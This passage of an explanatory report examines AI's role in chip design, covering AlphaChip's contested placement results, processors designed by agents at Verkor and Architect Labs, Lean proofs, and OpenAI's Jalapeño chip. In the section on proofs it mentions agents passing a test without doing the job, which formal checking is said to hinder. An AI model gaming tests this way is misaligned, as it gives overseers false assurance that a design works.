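0.092 + (0.5 × 0.509) + (0.5 × 0.829) = 0.761

Wire length makes up only about an eighth of the total score, so a layout with long wires can still score well if it is uncrowded. On BlackParrot at 7 nanometres, the human expert's layout scored much worse than AlphaChip's (1.186 compared with 0.908, where lower is better), but it had shorter wires and a timing violation a quarter as large.

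Cheng and colleagues then took 30 low-cost AlphaChip layouts and checked whether ranking them by cost gave the same order as ranking them by final quality. The correlation was 0.40 for wire length and less than 0.1 for timing, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Goldie and colleagues had criticized a similar test in 2023 for leaving out higher-cost layouts, a fair objection because comparing only good layouts tends to weaken any correlation. But engineers have to choose among good layouts, and cost was a poor guide to timing among these 30.

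Google could still object to parts of the retest. The team used eight GPUs, half as many as the *Nature* paper, although Google's researchers had recommended that setup. Because the team wanted to test the 2021 claims, they also excluded from the main comparison a newer program that Google now recommends for placing standard cells. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the version Google uses today.

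### Production use, Google's engineers and the best software

Google's best-supported claim is that it used AlphaChip in real chips. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) says Google has used it in four TPU generations. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chipmaker MediaTek extended the method for its own products. The counts come from Google, but Markov doesn't dispute that the company used the method. He suggests it may have done so on less critical blocks, as companies often do to try out their own tools. Goldie and colleagues reply that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts and would not risk a multi-billion-dollar project to support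 a research paper. Either way, production use shows that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, though other software might have produced equally good ones.

The claim that AlphaChip beat Google's engineers is plausible, but it rests on Google's own measurements. DeepMind's charts, as reported in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, show that the wires in AlphaChip's layouts were shorter than those in the engineers' layouts, by 3.2% for the v5e chip and 6.2% for Trillium. The charts don't show timing or power.

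Google's 2020 blind study is more informative. The engineer responsible for each of 20 TPU blocks ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip's layouts came first most often, followed by the engineers' and then the commercial tools'. The blind ranking makes bias less likely, but Google has not published the layouts or measurements, so nobody else can check how large the differences were or how much effort the engineers had put in.

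These results don't necessarily conflict with the human wins in San Diego. The people and circuits were different, and AlphaChip trains on blocks from earlier TPUs before it places new ones. Even Markov accepts that it could be useful for repeated revisions of the same design. TPU blocks may also be less tightly packed than typical commercial circuits, which would make a good placement easier to find.

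Public evidence goes against the claim that AlphaChip is better than the best conventional software. In the blind study, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties, but Google says that licences prevent it from publishing the full comparison. But Cadence allowed the San Diego team to publish the scripts for its tools. In tests that others can repeat, Cadence's placer produced shorter wires than AlphaChip on every circuit and used a tiny fraction of the computing power. Goldie and colleagues object that commercial software may have improved since their paper, perhaps by copying their ideas. The San Diego team tried versions of Cadence's placer dating back to 2019 on one circuit and found little difference between them.

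Google may still have an advantage on TPU blocks that no public test can detect. It could make a stronger case without revealing those blocks by running its current system on the San Diego circuits, with its own engineers choosing the settings. Until it publishes those results, AlphaChip is good evidence that machine learning can place parts of a commercial AI processor, but only weak evidence that it does so better than commercial software. Better test circuits would also help, and *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) reports that the field still lacks an open, realistic and varied set for macro placement. It proposes one that scores layouts after routing.

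## Processors designed by AI agents and not yet manufactured

AlphaChip arranges the blocks of a circuit that people have already designed. Two startups, Verkor and Architect Labs, have used language-model agents for much more of the work between specification and finished chip, and both present the results as working processor designs. Neither has announced a manufactured version, so the published speed and power figures come from simulation, FPGA measurements, or projections.

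### How an agent works through a design

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes Verkor's agent of the same name. The agent reads the specification and writes a design proposal, which it reviews by tracing sample instructions through the circuit one clock cycle at a time. It then writes RTL and a testbench for each block, runs the simulator, and corrects the code until the tests pass. Next it tests the whole processor and runs the layout tools. If the timing report lists signals that arrive too late, the agent changes the RTL.

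The agent makes its decisions using general-purpose language models, which Verkor doesn't name. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent stores the requirements and its earlier decisions in a separate memory and gives parts of the job to additional model sessions.

One bug in Verkor's test processor, VerCore, illustrates the loop. VerCore uses RISC-V, an open instruction set (the list of commands a processor can execute). It has a five-stage pipeline, so while one instruction writes its result, the four behind it are at earlier stages, such as fetching and decoding. By the time the processor identifies a jump, it has already fetched the next instruction in line and has to discard it.

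The agent ran the same program on VerCore and on Spike, a simulator that serves as a reference for how RISC-V instructions should behave. The two disagreed the third time the program stored a value in a register:

| | Register | Value (hexadecimal) |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | 2 | 3224 |
| VerCore | 5 | 300c |

The agent wrote a Python script to find the mismatch and then examined what each stage had been doing just before it. The instruction at address 2008 was a jump to address 2020, so the instruction at 200c should never have run. VerCore had recognized the jump correctly but had not discarded the instruction at 200c, which then wrote to register 5.

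Spike made this bug fairly easy to find because it provided the right answers to check against, as CVDP's test results did for the agents that could see them. A standard instruction set comes with such a reference, but most new chips don't. Krishna and colleagues expect design teams to do more of their verification work at the start so that the agent has a test to work toward.

### VerCore and its 219-word specification

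VerCore's specification is only 219 words long, but it settles most of the main design questions. It names the instruction set (basic 32-bit integer instructions plus multiplication) and requires five stages that handle instructions in order, one per clock tick. It also specifies how to build the registers, which layout software to use, and when signals must arrive and leave within each tick. The agent was to aim for 1.6 GHz, average no more than 1.5 ticks per instruction, and get the highest possible score on CoreMark, a small standard test program.

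After 12 hours without human help, the agent had produced several versions, each with a complete layout. The best ran at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark. Verkor compares this to an Intel Celeron laptop processor from 2011. The comparison is generous because VerCore's layout leaves out the caches, the fast memories that a finished processor needs, and its score comes from simulation. The paper's title calls VerCore "Linux-capable", but the paper names only two test programs, CoreMark and a checksum routine, and reports no attempt to start Linux.

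The clock speed is also hypothetical, because ASAP7, the 7-nanometre process design kit that the agent used, is an academic one.

VerCore belongs mainly to the second degree of design, implementing a human specification, though the agent made some smaller architectural choices within it. It built versions that lost one tick at each jump and versions that lost two, took both kinds through to layout, and found that the one-tick version could still run fast enough. It also chose a fast multiplier design that the specification didn't mention. Both techniques are established. Krishna and colleagues point out that the one-tick penalty dates back to the original MIPS processor.

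Results depended heavily on how people worded the specification. When the specification included a sentence limiting ticks per instruction, the agent added a counter to its testbench and checked the limit itself. It sometimes produced a processor that handled jumps much less efficiently when that sentence was omitted. An engineer therefore has to anticipate likely weaknesses and express each as a number that a program can measure.

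The models also made errors that an experienced engineer would probably have avoided. In one case, when signals arrived late, the agent began splitting the pipeline into more stages before looking for a simpler cause. In another, it reasoned that fewer dependent lines of Verilog would make a faster circuit, a confusion of circuits with software that benchmark researchers have also seen. Timing reports eventually exposed these mistakes, but each one wasted time and tokens. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects will still have to guide such systems.

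Verkor does not report the cost or the exact token count for VerCore. It says only that an agent must be able to keep working toward its goal over "many tens of billions of tokens", and that it stopped the run once the agent had used a set number of tokens.

### A similar processor for about ten dollars

An independent researcher has since reached the same clock speed at a much lower cost. Hsu, in *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, used two public models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, through a $200-a-month consumer subscription and ran the layout tools on one desktop computer. Hsu wrote four specifications of 50–100 lines each, and the agent did the rest:

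| Run | Manufacturing kit | Clock speed | Cost at public token prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor without a pipeline | SkyWater, 130 nm | 100 MHz | $3.60 |
| Five-stage pipeline | SkyWater, 130 nm | 124 MHz | $2.59 |
| Same RTL, new kit | ASAP7, 7 nm | 1.50 GHz | $2.70 |
| Same RTL, tighter timing target | ASAP7, 7 nm | 1.55 GHz | $0.91 |

The four runs took 2 hours and 34 minutes in total, although a summary graphic in the same paper lists four hours. They used about 25 million tokens. If Verkor used tens of billions, it used between 400 and 4,000 times as many as Hsu.

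The $9.80 total may be too low. Hsu's log records about 2,500 output tokens for the second run, in which the agent wrote a 742-line Verilog module and its tests. That is only about three tokens per line before counting the tests, so the log probably omits some output. But output accounts for little of the cost, and even fifty times as much would only roughly double the total.

Hsu's processor is simpler than VerCore. It has no multiplier, loses two clock cycles at each taken branch, and has no CoreMark score, so matching VerCore's clock speed doesn't mean it would run programs as fast. Its specifications also required less exploration. The agent never had to change the RTL to meet a timing target, whereas Verkor's agent spent many of its tokens building and comparing alternatives.

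The table also shows that clock speed is a poor measure of the designer's skill. The same RTL went from 124 MHz to 1.50 GHz when the agent changed the kit, although the first figure could have been higher if Hsu had asked for more than 100 MHz. For the ASAP7 layout, the agent started from a configuration file that comes with the OpenROAD scripts and was written for the same kind of processor. Much of the speed therefore comes from the kit and the conventional layout software.

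The agent ran 40 standard RISC-V tests on both the RTL and the gates of the finished layout, and all of them passed. It checked the first processor against the Spike simulator by comparing instruction counts, then used that processor as the reference for the others. This is a weaker check than Design Conductor's comparison of every stored value, because two processors can run the same number of instructions and still behave differently. Hsu ran each design once, but cites a separate set of ten runs, still under review, in which the agent introduced an average of 2.8 bugs per run and eventually finished every layout.

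### Harder tasks for Verkor's agent

Many RISC-V processors are available online, and some critics suggested that the models had seen them in training. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) calls this objection specious, but it is reasonable for a five-stage processor, which students often build as an exercise. The paper gives a better answer by testing a second version of the agent on a design with no known public equivalent.

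That design is VerTQ, a circuit that helps run language models. While writing text, a model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token, and these quickly fill up memory. Google published a method for compressing them called TurboQuant. VerTQ sits between the processor and the memory, compresses the numbers by a factor of 4.3, and does some of the model's calculations on them without decompressing them first. The agent worked for 80 hours and used 12 times as many tokens as for VerCore.

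People gave the agent less detail for VerTQ than for VerCore. They supplied the TurboQuant papers and a software version to check against, specified the target FPGA and a 125 MHz clock, and tentatively suggested where VerTQ should sit in the system. The agent worked out the block structure, including how to divide the circuit across three of the FPGA's four pieces of silicon so that few signals had to cross between them. VerTQ therefore comes closer than VerCore to the third degree, in which the agent chooses the architecture.

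However, Verkor sometimes gives the agent too much credit. For another task, an encryption circuit, Krishna and colleagues found it interesting that the agent chose very different structures for the FPGA and the 7-nanometre layout. But a person had already made that choice in the instructions, which the paper reproduces. The instructions stated that the FPGA structure would be too slow at 7 nanometres and that the agent would need to divide the key component into many pipeline stages. The agent then did the difficult work of carrying this out.

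VerTQ also got only a light test. The agent used design software to fit the circuit to the FPGA but checked its behaviour in simulation. The largest simulation ran all the layers of a small language model, but on only 64 tokens of text, because Verkor was short of simulation servers. In ordinary use, such a circuit might have to handle tens of thousands of tokens. The user told the agent to leave out all error handling, which a commercial product would normally need.

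The new version sometimes set clock targets that were too high, or rewrote RTL when a small change to a layout script would have been enough. When asked how many arithmetic units a design contained, it could take 20 minutes to recheck the code before answering. Krishna and colleagues now regard human review as the main bottleneck.

### Redwood and its projected efficiency

Unlike Verkor, Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, ran its first design on an actual FPGA. The design, Redwood, is an accelerator for running language models on robots and drones. According to *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote a high-level specification, and the company's AI system produced everything below that level in under two weeks, including the RTL, the tests, some formal proofs and the software that runs on the chip. When the architects changed the specification, the system had a retested version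 running on the FPGA within 48 hours.

The company's main claim is that Redwood would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, explains that this compares a measured Jetson with an estimate for a version of Redwood that doesn't exist yet. The Russian article *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* gives the underlying numbers, for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters:

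| | Clock | Tokens per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood on the FPGA, measured | 250 MHz | 12.1 | Not given |
| Jetson Orin Nano, measured | 1,020 MHz | 28 | 2.59 W |
| Redwood at 8 nanometres, projected | | 49 | 1.335 W |

On the hardware that exists, Redwood was less than half as fast as the Jetson. The projected speed is what Redwood would reach if it ran at the Jetson's clock speed and its output rose in proportion:

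12.1 × (1,020 / 250) ≈ 49 tokens per second

The rest follows from the table:

speed advantage = 49 / 28 = 1.75

power advantage = 2.59 / 1.335 ≈ 1.94

advantage per watt = 1.75 × 1.94 ≈ 3.4

Redwood seems to do more work per clock cycle, which is a real result for a design that took two weeks. To turn that into more tokens per second, the manufactured chip must reach roughly 1,020 MHz, and it would need about 580 MHz just to match the Jetson. Memory must also be fast enough, because the chip rereads the language model's parameters for each new token, and a faster processor clock doesn't speed up memory.

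The power figure is even less certain, because an FPGA uses far more power than a dedicated chip and so can't show directly how much the finished chip would use. If the finished chip used twice the projected power, its advantage per watt would fall from 3.4 times to 1.7 times. The projection also assumes a Samsung process, while Architect Labs is working towards production at TSMC, so even the first manufactured Redwood may not provide an exact test of the projection. NVIDIA has announced a successor to the Jetson for the first half of 2027, which it says will be twice as fast as the current improved version.

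With Redwood, too, the AI system implemented a human specification. It tried several internal structures for some blocks and compared their size and timing, but the main structure apparently came from the two architects, since Buntz describes their document as an architectural specification. Architect Labs also had a language model running on Redwood suggest improvements to Redwood's design, a much narrower task than designing a chip.

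The system reached 95% test coverage on every block, and the first version it moved from simulation to the FPGA showed no errors. These results are encouraging but don't prove that the design is correct. In DVBench, agents' tests with at least 90% coverage still missed planted faults in more than a quarter of cases. Peddie's *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* fairly describes the project as a prototype and a projection.

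### Frostbite and its new instruction set

The company gave its agents much more freedom in its next design, a general-purpose processor called Frostbite. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that the agents chose its instruction set as well as its structure. People chose the programs it had to run well and, according to Hardwareluxx's *KI-Agenten entwerfen eine CPU-Architektur für Interaktionsnetze*, the criteria for scoring it. The agents then read research papers, built simple models of several ideas, and settled on interaction nets.

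An interaction net represents a program as a graph of connected nodes, and the processor runs it by replacing connected pairs of nodes according to fixed rules. In simplified form, the calculation (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) has one group of nodes for each addition, and both groups connect to a multiplication. The groups share no nodes, so the processor can replace the first with 3 and the second with 7 at the same time or in either order, then multiply to get 21. If the additions run at the same time, the three operations take only two steps.

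Architect Labs gives a larger example, placing five queens on a 5 × 5 chessboard so that none can attack another. As an interaction net, the search takes 3,183 operations, and the longest chain of dependent operations is 262, so about 12 operations can run at once on average (3,183 / 262). Many conventional processors use special circuits to detect which instructions depend on each other as a program runs. An interaction net's graph already contains this information. Each value also has exactly one user, so Frostbite can keep data in small memories beside each of its processing units, called tiles, and doesn't need the complicated circuits that keep shared memory consistent.

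The French researcher Yves Lafont introduced interaction nets in 1990, so the agents did not invent them, although Architect Labs says that its agents began with "zero architectural priors". Programmers had also already built software to run interaction nets on ordinary chips. *hvm 2.0.22* reports that one such program ran 13 times as fast with 16 threads as with one. The agents recognized that interaction nets suited the chosen programs and built a complete processor around them. Frostbite still belongs in the third degree of design, since human architects also draw on published ideas. Among the designs by Verkor and Architect Labs, it is the clearest example of AI choosing an architecture.

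The agents' first plan was a 141-page document, which the team deleted after the first RTL showed that many of its numbers were physically impossible. The agents then built a software model of the chip that ran about 200 times faster than an RTL simulation. Its power estimates were initially wrong by up to almost 250%, but an automatic procedure adjusted the model until it came within 5% of the circuit's figures. The agents used the model to test 58 changes and kept 37. Idle tiles also came to take work from their neighbours, which no person had specified, although software for parallel computers has long used the same technique.

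Architect Labs compared a group of four tiles with a conventional processor core of similar size. On 25 programs, Frostbite's performance per watt was higher by these factors:

| Programs | Advantage per watt |
|---|---|
| 10 used to tune the design | 6.02 |
| 15 held out until the final test | 3.83 |
| All 25 | 4.59 |
| Best result, a two-dimensional convolution (held out) | 23.12 |
| Worst result, recursive Fibonacci numbers (held out) | 1.15 |

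The overall figure is a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and takes the 25th root:

6.02^(10/25) × 3.83^(15/25) ≈ 4.59

The held-out result of 3.83, rightly published separately, is a better estimate of how Frostbite would handle new programs because the agents could not adapt the design to those tests. Results varied widely, and a buyer with programs like the Fibonacci test would gain almost nothing.

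Even the 3.83 figure is hard to interpret because of the core used for comparison. Architect Labs says it can't name that core for legal reasons, so nobody else can check whether it is a good one. The core can start two instructions per clock cycle but has to run them in order, and the test compared just one of them with four Frostbite tiles on programs that may contain a lot of parallel work. A fairer test of a general-purpose processor would include several conventional cores working together and cores that can reorder instructions. The company says it plans both comparisons.

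Frostbite's advantage comes from using a smaller share of its energy to handle instructions. Leaving aside the clock network, it used 6% of its energy to fetch, decode and issue instructions, compared with 27% in the conventional core. But it used 26% to move data and work between tiles. All these figures come from a simulated 7-nanometre design. Hardwareluxx expects Frostbite to be most useful at first as a specialized processor for parallel tasks, since general use would also require a lot of software for its new instruction set.

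Frostbite's layout also gives reason to doubt the projection for Redwood. Frostbite appeared to reach 800 MHz after logic synthesis but only 500 MHz in the final layout, once the software had accounted for the wires. Redwood has not yet gone through physical design for manufacture. If it lost the same share of its projected clock speed at that stage, it would produce about 31 tokens per second, slightly more than the Jetson's 28.

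### Proofs that a computer can check

A new instruction set has no equivalent of Spike, so Frostbite's agents had to produce their own reference. They wrote the specification in ASL, a language made by Architect Labs. Software translates ASL into Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. Hardwareluxx reports more than 800,000 lines of Lean for the chip's 31 blocks.

A proof can cover cases that no simulation could ever get through. For a one-bit adder, the claim to prove is that the outputs always represent the sum of the inputs:

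sum + 2 × cout = a + b + cin

A computer can check all eight cases. A 32-bit adder has far too many to check, but a proof can build up from one column to the next. Let A, B and S be the numbers formed by the lowest *n* bits of the two inputs and of the result, let c₀ be the initial carry, and let c be the carry out of those *n* columns. Suppose these columns are correct:

S + 2ⁿ × c = A + B + c₀

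The next column is a one-bit adder with inputs a, b and c, and outputs s and c′, so it satisfies s + 2c′ = a + b + c. Multiplying this by 2ⁿ and adding it to the first equation gives:

(S + 2ⁿ × s) + 2ⁿ⁺¹ × c′ = (A + 2ⁿ × a) + (B + 2ⁿ × b) + c₀

This is the same claim for *n* + 1 columns. Since the claim holds for one column, it holds for 32 by induction, and the proof doesn't have to list the cases.

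Lean checks every step of a proof with a small program called a kernel, so an engineer can accept a proof that passes without trusting the language model that wrote it. This makes proof well suited to work by agents. According to Tom's Hardware, Architect Labs says the method prevents a large class of bugs and makes it harder for agents to pass a test without doing the job.

The kernel checks only that the proof supports the stated claim. If the specification omitted the carry input, an adder that ignored it could pass with a valid proof. People also need to trust the translation from ASL to Lean and confirm that the RTL matches what the proof describes. For Frostbite, the number of lines doesn't show how much of the chip's behaviour the proofs cover. Proofs of this kind also don't cover power or signal delays.

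The technique is older than language models, but it used to take expert teams years. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person directing a fleet of AI agents built a system, from application software down to a chip layout, in five weeks using consumer products. The agents also helped to prove a theorem from 1990 that underlies the work. Some layers of the system are verified more strongly than others. Unlike VerCore, Redwood and Frostbite, this design has reached tape-out, on a shared manufacturing run open to the community. The chips will have to be tested after they are returned to establish whether they work.

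### What an FPGA can and can't test

An FPGA can run a design long enough to reveal faults that a short simulation misses. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents designed a processor that can handle three instructions per clock cycle and run them out of order. This kind of processor is much harder to get right than VerCore's simple pipeline. On the FPGA, it completed 730.6 iterations of the CoreMark benchmark per second at about 130 MHz.

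The researchers compare processors by dividing this score by the clock speed in megahertz, which gives 5.61. That was 12% higher than the figure for NaxRiscv, the processor with the best published result in their comparison. The same calculation for VerCore gives 3,261 / 1,480, or about 2.2. VerCore's total score is higher only because of its 1.48 GHz clock speed, which was simulated, whereas the FPGA result was measured.

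During development, one modified version of the processor ran normally for 237 rounds of the CoreMark benchmark, then became permanently slower at round 238. Reaching that round takes about 42 million clock cycles. An FPGA running at the final design's speed completes them in about a third of a second, but a detailed simulation can take hours. A simulation of only a few rounds would have missed the slowdown. The agents traced it to the part of the processor that predicts jumps.

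An FPGA test reveals much less about how a manufactured chip will perform. An FPGA builds the circuit from ready-made logic and wiring, so its speed and power use differ from the final chip's. The test also can't show whether the final chip's power lines will hold a steady voltage, how its transistors will vary from one chip to the next, or whether the factory will make enough working copies. Layout tools estimate some of these effects from the process design kit, but the ASAP7 kit isn't based on real factory data. VerCore would need a new layout with a commercial kit before anyone could manufacture it. Redwood still has to go through physical design before TSMC can make it, and Architect Labs has given no manufacturing date for Frostbite.

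## Manufactured chips in which AI did part of the design

Several manufactured chips contain circuits that AI designed or improved, including a simple processor from China, NVIDIA's H100 and OpenAI's Jalapeño. Engineers can measure the speed and power use of a manufactured chip, which they could only estimate from an FPGA. But these measurements don't show how much AI contributed. To work that out, engineers would need to know what the same team would have built without AI, and companies almost never design a chip twice.

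### A processor inferred from examples

In 2023, a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a RISC-V processor whose design a program had worked out from examples of correct inputs and outputs. According to The Decoder's *Chinese researchers show CPU designed by AI*, the program took five hours, and the chip ran Linux and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX from 1991. The chip was made with a 65-nanometre process and ran at 300 MHz.

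The program, which was not a language model, built a binary speculation diagram, a chart that predicts an output bit from a series of yes-or-no questions about the input bits. Wherever the program had not yet added a question, it guessed that the output was always 0 or always 1, whichever was more common in the examples.

The carry output of the one-bit adder shows how this works. Suppose the program begins with a question about *a*. When *a* is 0, the carry is 0 in three of the four cases, so the program guesses 0. When *a* is 1, the carry is 1 in three of the four cases, so it guesses 1. With one question, the diagram is already right in six of the eight cases. The program then adds a question about *b*:

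| a | b | Carry output in the examples | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Always 0 | Keeps 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Same as *cin* | Adds a question about *cin* |
| 1 | 0 | Same as *cin* | Reuses the question above |
| 1 | 1 | Always 1 | Keeps 1 |

The diagram is now correct in all eight cases, and each question becomes a small switch in the finished circuit. Reusing questions keeps the circuit from growing too large.

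For a whole processor, the program has to work from a sample of the possible inputs, so a wrong guess about a rare case can go undetected. At 300 MHz, a circuit that was wrong once in a billion clock ticks would make an error about every three seconds, so running Linux is a fairly good test of the design.

The program also needs correct outputs to learn from, much as Verkor's agent needed Spike. The team claimed that its program worked 1,000 times faster than human designers, but no human team did the same job alongside it for comparison. The team also claimed that the program had rediscovered the von Neumann architecture of 1945, in which a processor fetches its instructions from the same memory as its data. The rediscovery is less surprising given that any circuit that reproduces the behaviour of a RISC-V processor has to fetch and carry out instructions.

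### How a search can shrink an adder

NVIDIA's PrefixRL works on a much smaller problem, improving the adders inside a processor, which engineers have been refining for more than 50 years. It searches for better versions of the circuit that computes carries in advance.

Such a circuit starts with two facts about each column. A column *produces* a carry if both of its input bits are 1, and it *passes on* an incoming carry if exactly one of them is 1. A small block of gates, called a combiner here, merges the facts about two neighbouring groups of columns into facts about the larger group:

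produces = (high group produces) OR (high group passes on AND low group produces)

passes on = (high group passes on) AND (low group passes on)

A four-bit adder with no initial carry needs the facts for columns 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. Engineers can chain the combiners so that each waits for the one before. They can also use the Kogge–Stone arrangement, published in 1973, which is faster but needs more combiners:

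| Arrangement | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Combiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Kogge–Stone | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | 1–3, 1–4 | | 5 |
| Kogge–Stone without 2–3 | 1–2, 3–4 | 1–3, 1–4 | | 4 |

Kogge–Stone gets the result for columns 1–3 by merging column 1 with group 2–3. Merging group 1–2 with column 3 gives the same result, and group 1–2 is ready at the same time as group 2–3. A program that tries deleting combiners and reconnecting the rest will find a design without group 2–3, which uses a fifth fewer combiners and takes no more steps.

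However, group 1–2 now has to drive two combiners instead of one, and a gate with more to drive switches more slowly. Whether the smaller version is better depends on the manufacturing process and on how fast the adder has to be. PrefixRL therefore adds or removes one combiner at a time, has conventional software synthesize the result, and learns from the area and delay that the software calculates.

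Engineers have long known the four-combiner version too. But an adder with 64 columns has vastly more possible arrangements, and the textbook designs are mostly regular patterns that a person can describe and remember. A search can also use irregular patterns safely, because formal tools can prove that the new adder gives the same answers as the old one. NVIDIA says that it used circuits from this work in the H100, a data-centre processor it announced in 2022, and that the adders beat those from commercial tools.

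In 2025, Google DeepMind reported a similar improvement from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes changes to code and an automatic test scores them. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU. The change was correct, but Google said the synthesis software later made the same saving independently, so the finished circuit would probably have been just as small without AlphaEvolve.

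### What people and AI did on Jalapeño

Jalapeño is a far bigger project than either of these circuits. It is a processor for running a trained language model to answer users (inference), and TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. OpenAI announced the chip in June 2026 and described it in more detail in August at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip designers.

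Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that the team averaged fewer than 100 people. OpenAI's engineers designed the processor, its memory system and the network that connects the chips. Broadcom, a chip company, mainly handled the physical design and manufacturing. Celestica worked on the circuit boards and racks, according to OpenAI's announcement (2026).

AI helped mostly with the code. The team wrote more than half of the core in XLS, an open-source high-level synthesis tool that began at Google and turns code resembling ordinary software into Verilog. Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* (2026) quotes Chris Leary of OpenAI as saying the models were much better at things that looked like software. This fits the benchmark results, in which models often handled the timing of Verilog badly. However, the share of the core written in XLS doesn't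 indicate how much of the code a model wrote.

AI contributed much less to the physical design, which still depended on Broadcom and on human engineers. OpenAI used the standard EDA tools to sign off the chip. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that there was "no real alternative today". He has also said OpenAI does not claim that just anyone could build such a chip using only Codex.

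On the scale of four degrees, the models tuned circuits and implemented parts of a human specification. By every account OpenAI has given, its engineers decided to build an inference chip and designed the architecture, in which each of 64 cores has its own slice of memory so that data travels as little as possible.

### The gains in its arithmetic circuits

The best evidence of what AI added to Jalapeño is a set of comparisons between individual circuits. AI processors spend most of their effort multiplying and adding numbers in short formats, such as BF16 (16 bits) and FP4 (4 bits), and often keep the running totals in a longer one, FP32 (32 bits). The matrix unit multiplies whole grids of numbers, while the vector unit applies one operation to many numbers at once. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures:

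| Part | Gain over the human baseline |
|---|---|
| BF16 multiplier | 56% |
| FP4 dot product, which multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the results | 21% |
| FP32 accumulator, which keeps a running total | 10% |
| Matrix unit | 10% less area |
| Vector unit | 8% less area |

The first three figures are improvements in power, performance and area (PPA), with no indication of whether the circuits became faster, smaller or more power-efficient, so the 56% is hard to interpret. The area figures are clearer, though OpenAI later gave a higher saving for the vector unit, about 13%. It described both area figures as the team's estimates and counted only standard cells, so the earlier number may have been measured differently.

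OpenAI started with o3-mini, a fairly small model, in early 2025. In one case, a model redesigned a multiplier to use about 15% less cell area and finish in one clock cycle instead of two. Finishing in one cycle can itself save area, because the circuit doesn't need registers to hold intermediate results. The models also found hardware that several operations in the vector unit could share. According to Tom's Hardware, the savings let the team fit some circuitry into a block of the chip that otherwise had no room for it, although OpenAI won't say what the circuitry was.

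Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that these savings apply to individual logic blocks, so they are smaller as a share of the whole chip. If the matrix unit's standard cells took up 30% of the chip, for example, a 10% saving there would free 3% of the total. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had spoken of "massive area reductions" a month before tape-out, in remarks quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of AI hardware* (2025). The later figures are more modest, though many chip designers would still welcome a 10% saving.

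How impressive the gains are also depends on the baseline. Brockman said the models had improved components that people had already optimized. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that he also said human designers would have needed weeks to find the same improvements, which suggests that the engineers could have found them without AI, only more slowly. Ho says the team started without any existing code. A multiplier that a new team wrote in a hurry is easier to improve than one that a company has refined over several generations, and OpenAI has not published the baseline circuits.

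OpenAI calls the optimizations "silicon proven", meaning that the circuits worked in the manufactured chips. This is good evidence that the models' changes were correct, but it doesn't test the area savings, because nobody manufactured the human versions for comparison.

### Why sources give nine, sixteen or twenty months

Reports of how long Jalapeño took differ by a factor of two. In an interview with Ho, Lorica (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip*, mentions having heard nine, 16 and 19 months. The figures are compatible, since they start and stop at different points:

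| What the figure covers | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First RTL to tape-out | February 2025 | November 2025 | 9 months |
| First hiring to tape-out | Mid-2024 | November 2025 | About 16 months |
| First architecture to first chip | About autumn 2024 | May 2026 | Under 20 months |

The 16-month figure comes from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The autumn 2024 date is an inference from the "less than 20 months" that Infobae and Xataka report. The 19 months that Lorica had heard probably refer to the same period.

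OpenAI's announcement said the nine months ran from "initial design" to tape-out, which makes the project sound shorter than it was. The team had already worked on the architecture for several months before it wrote its first RTL. Manufacturing took about six months after tape-out, so 15 months passed between the first RTL and a working chip.

Ho says the old norm was 18 months to two years, but doesn't specify what period that covers. If it runs from first RTL to tape-out, OpenAI cut it by at least half. If it covers the whole project up to tape-out, OpenAI's comparable figure is 16 months, a saving of 11% to 33%.

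Shan and colleagues accept that AI sped up the work, but they also credit a large budget, pragmatic design decisions and an exceptionally good team. Ho says the team avoided difficult new techniques, such as stacking chips. He won't promise that the next chip will be finished in nine months, but he says it should take less time than it would without AI.

OpenAI continued the design work after tape-out and has since produced a revised version of the chip, which reportedly does up to 25% more work per watt than the first. Tom's Hardware calls this closer to the improvement expected from a new generation than from a revision, and suspects that the first version contained design oversights. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether people or models were responsible for any such oversights. A slower project might have caught some of them before manufacturing, in which case fixing them later used up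 part of the time saved before tape-out.

### Speed, software and deployment

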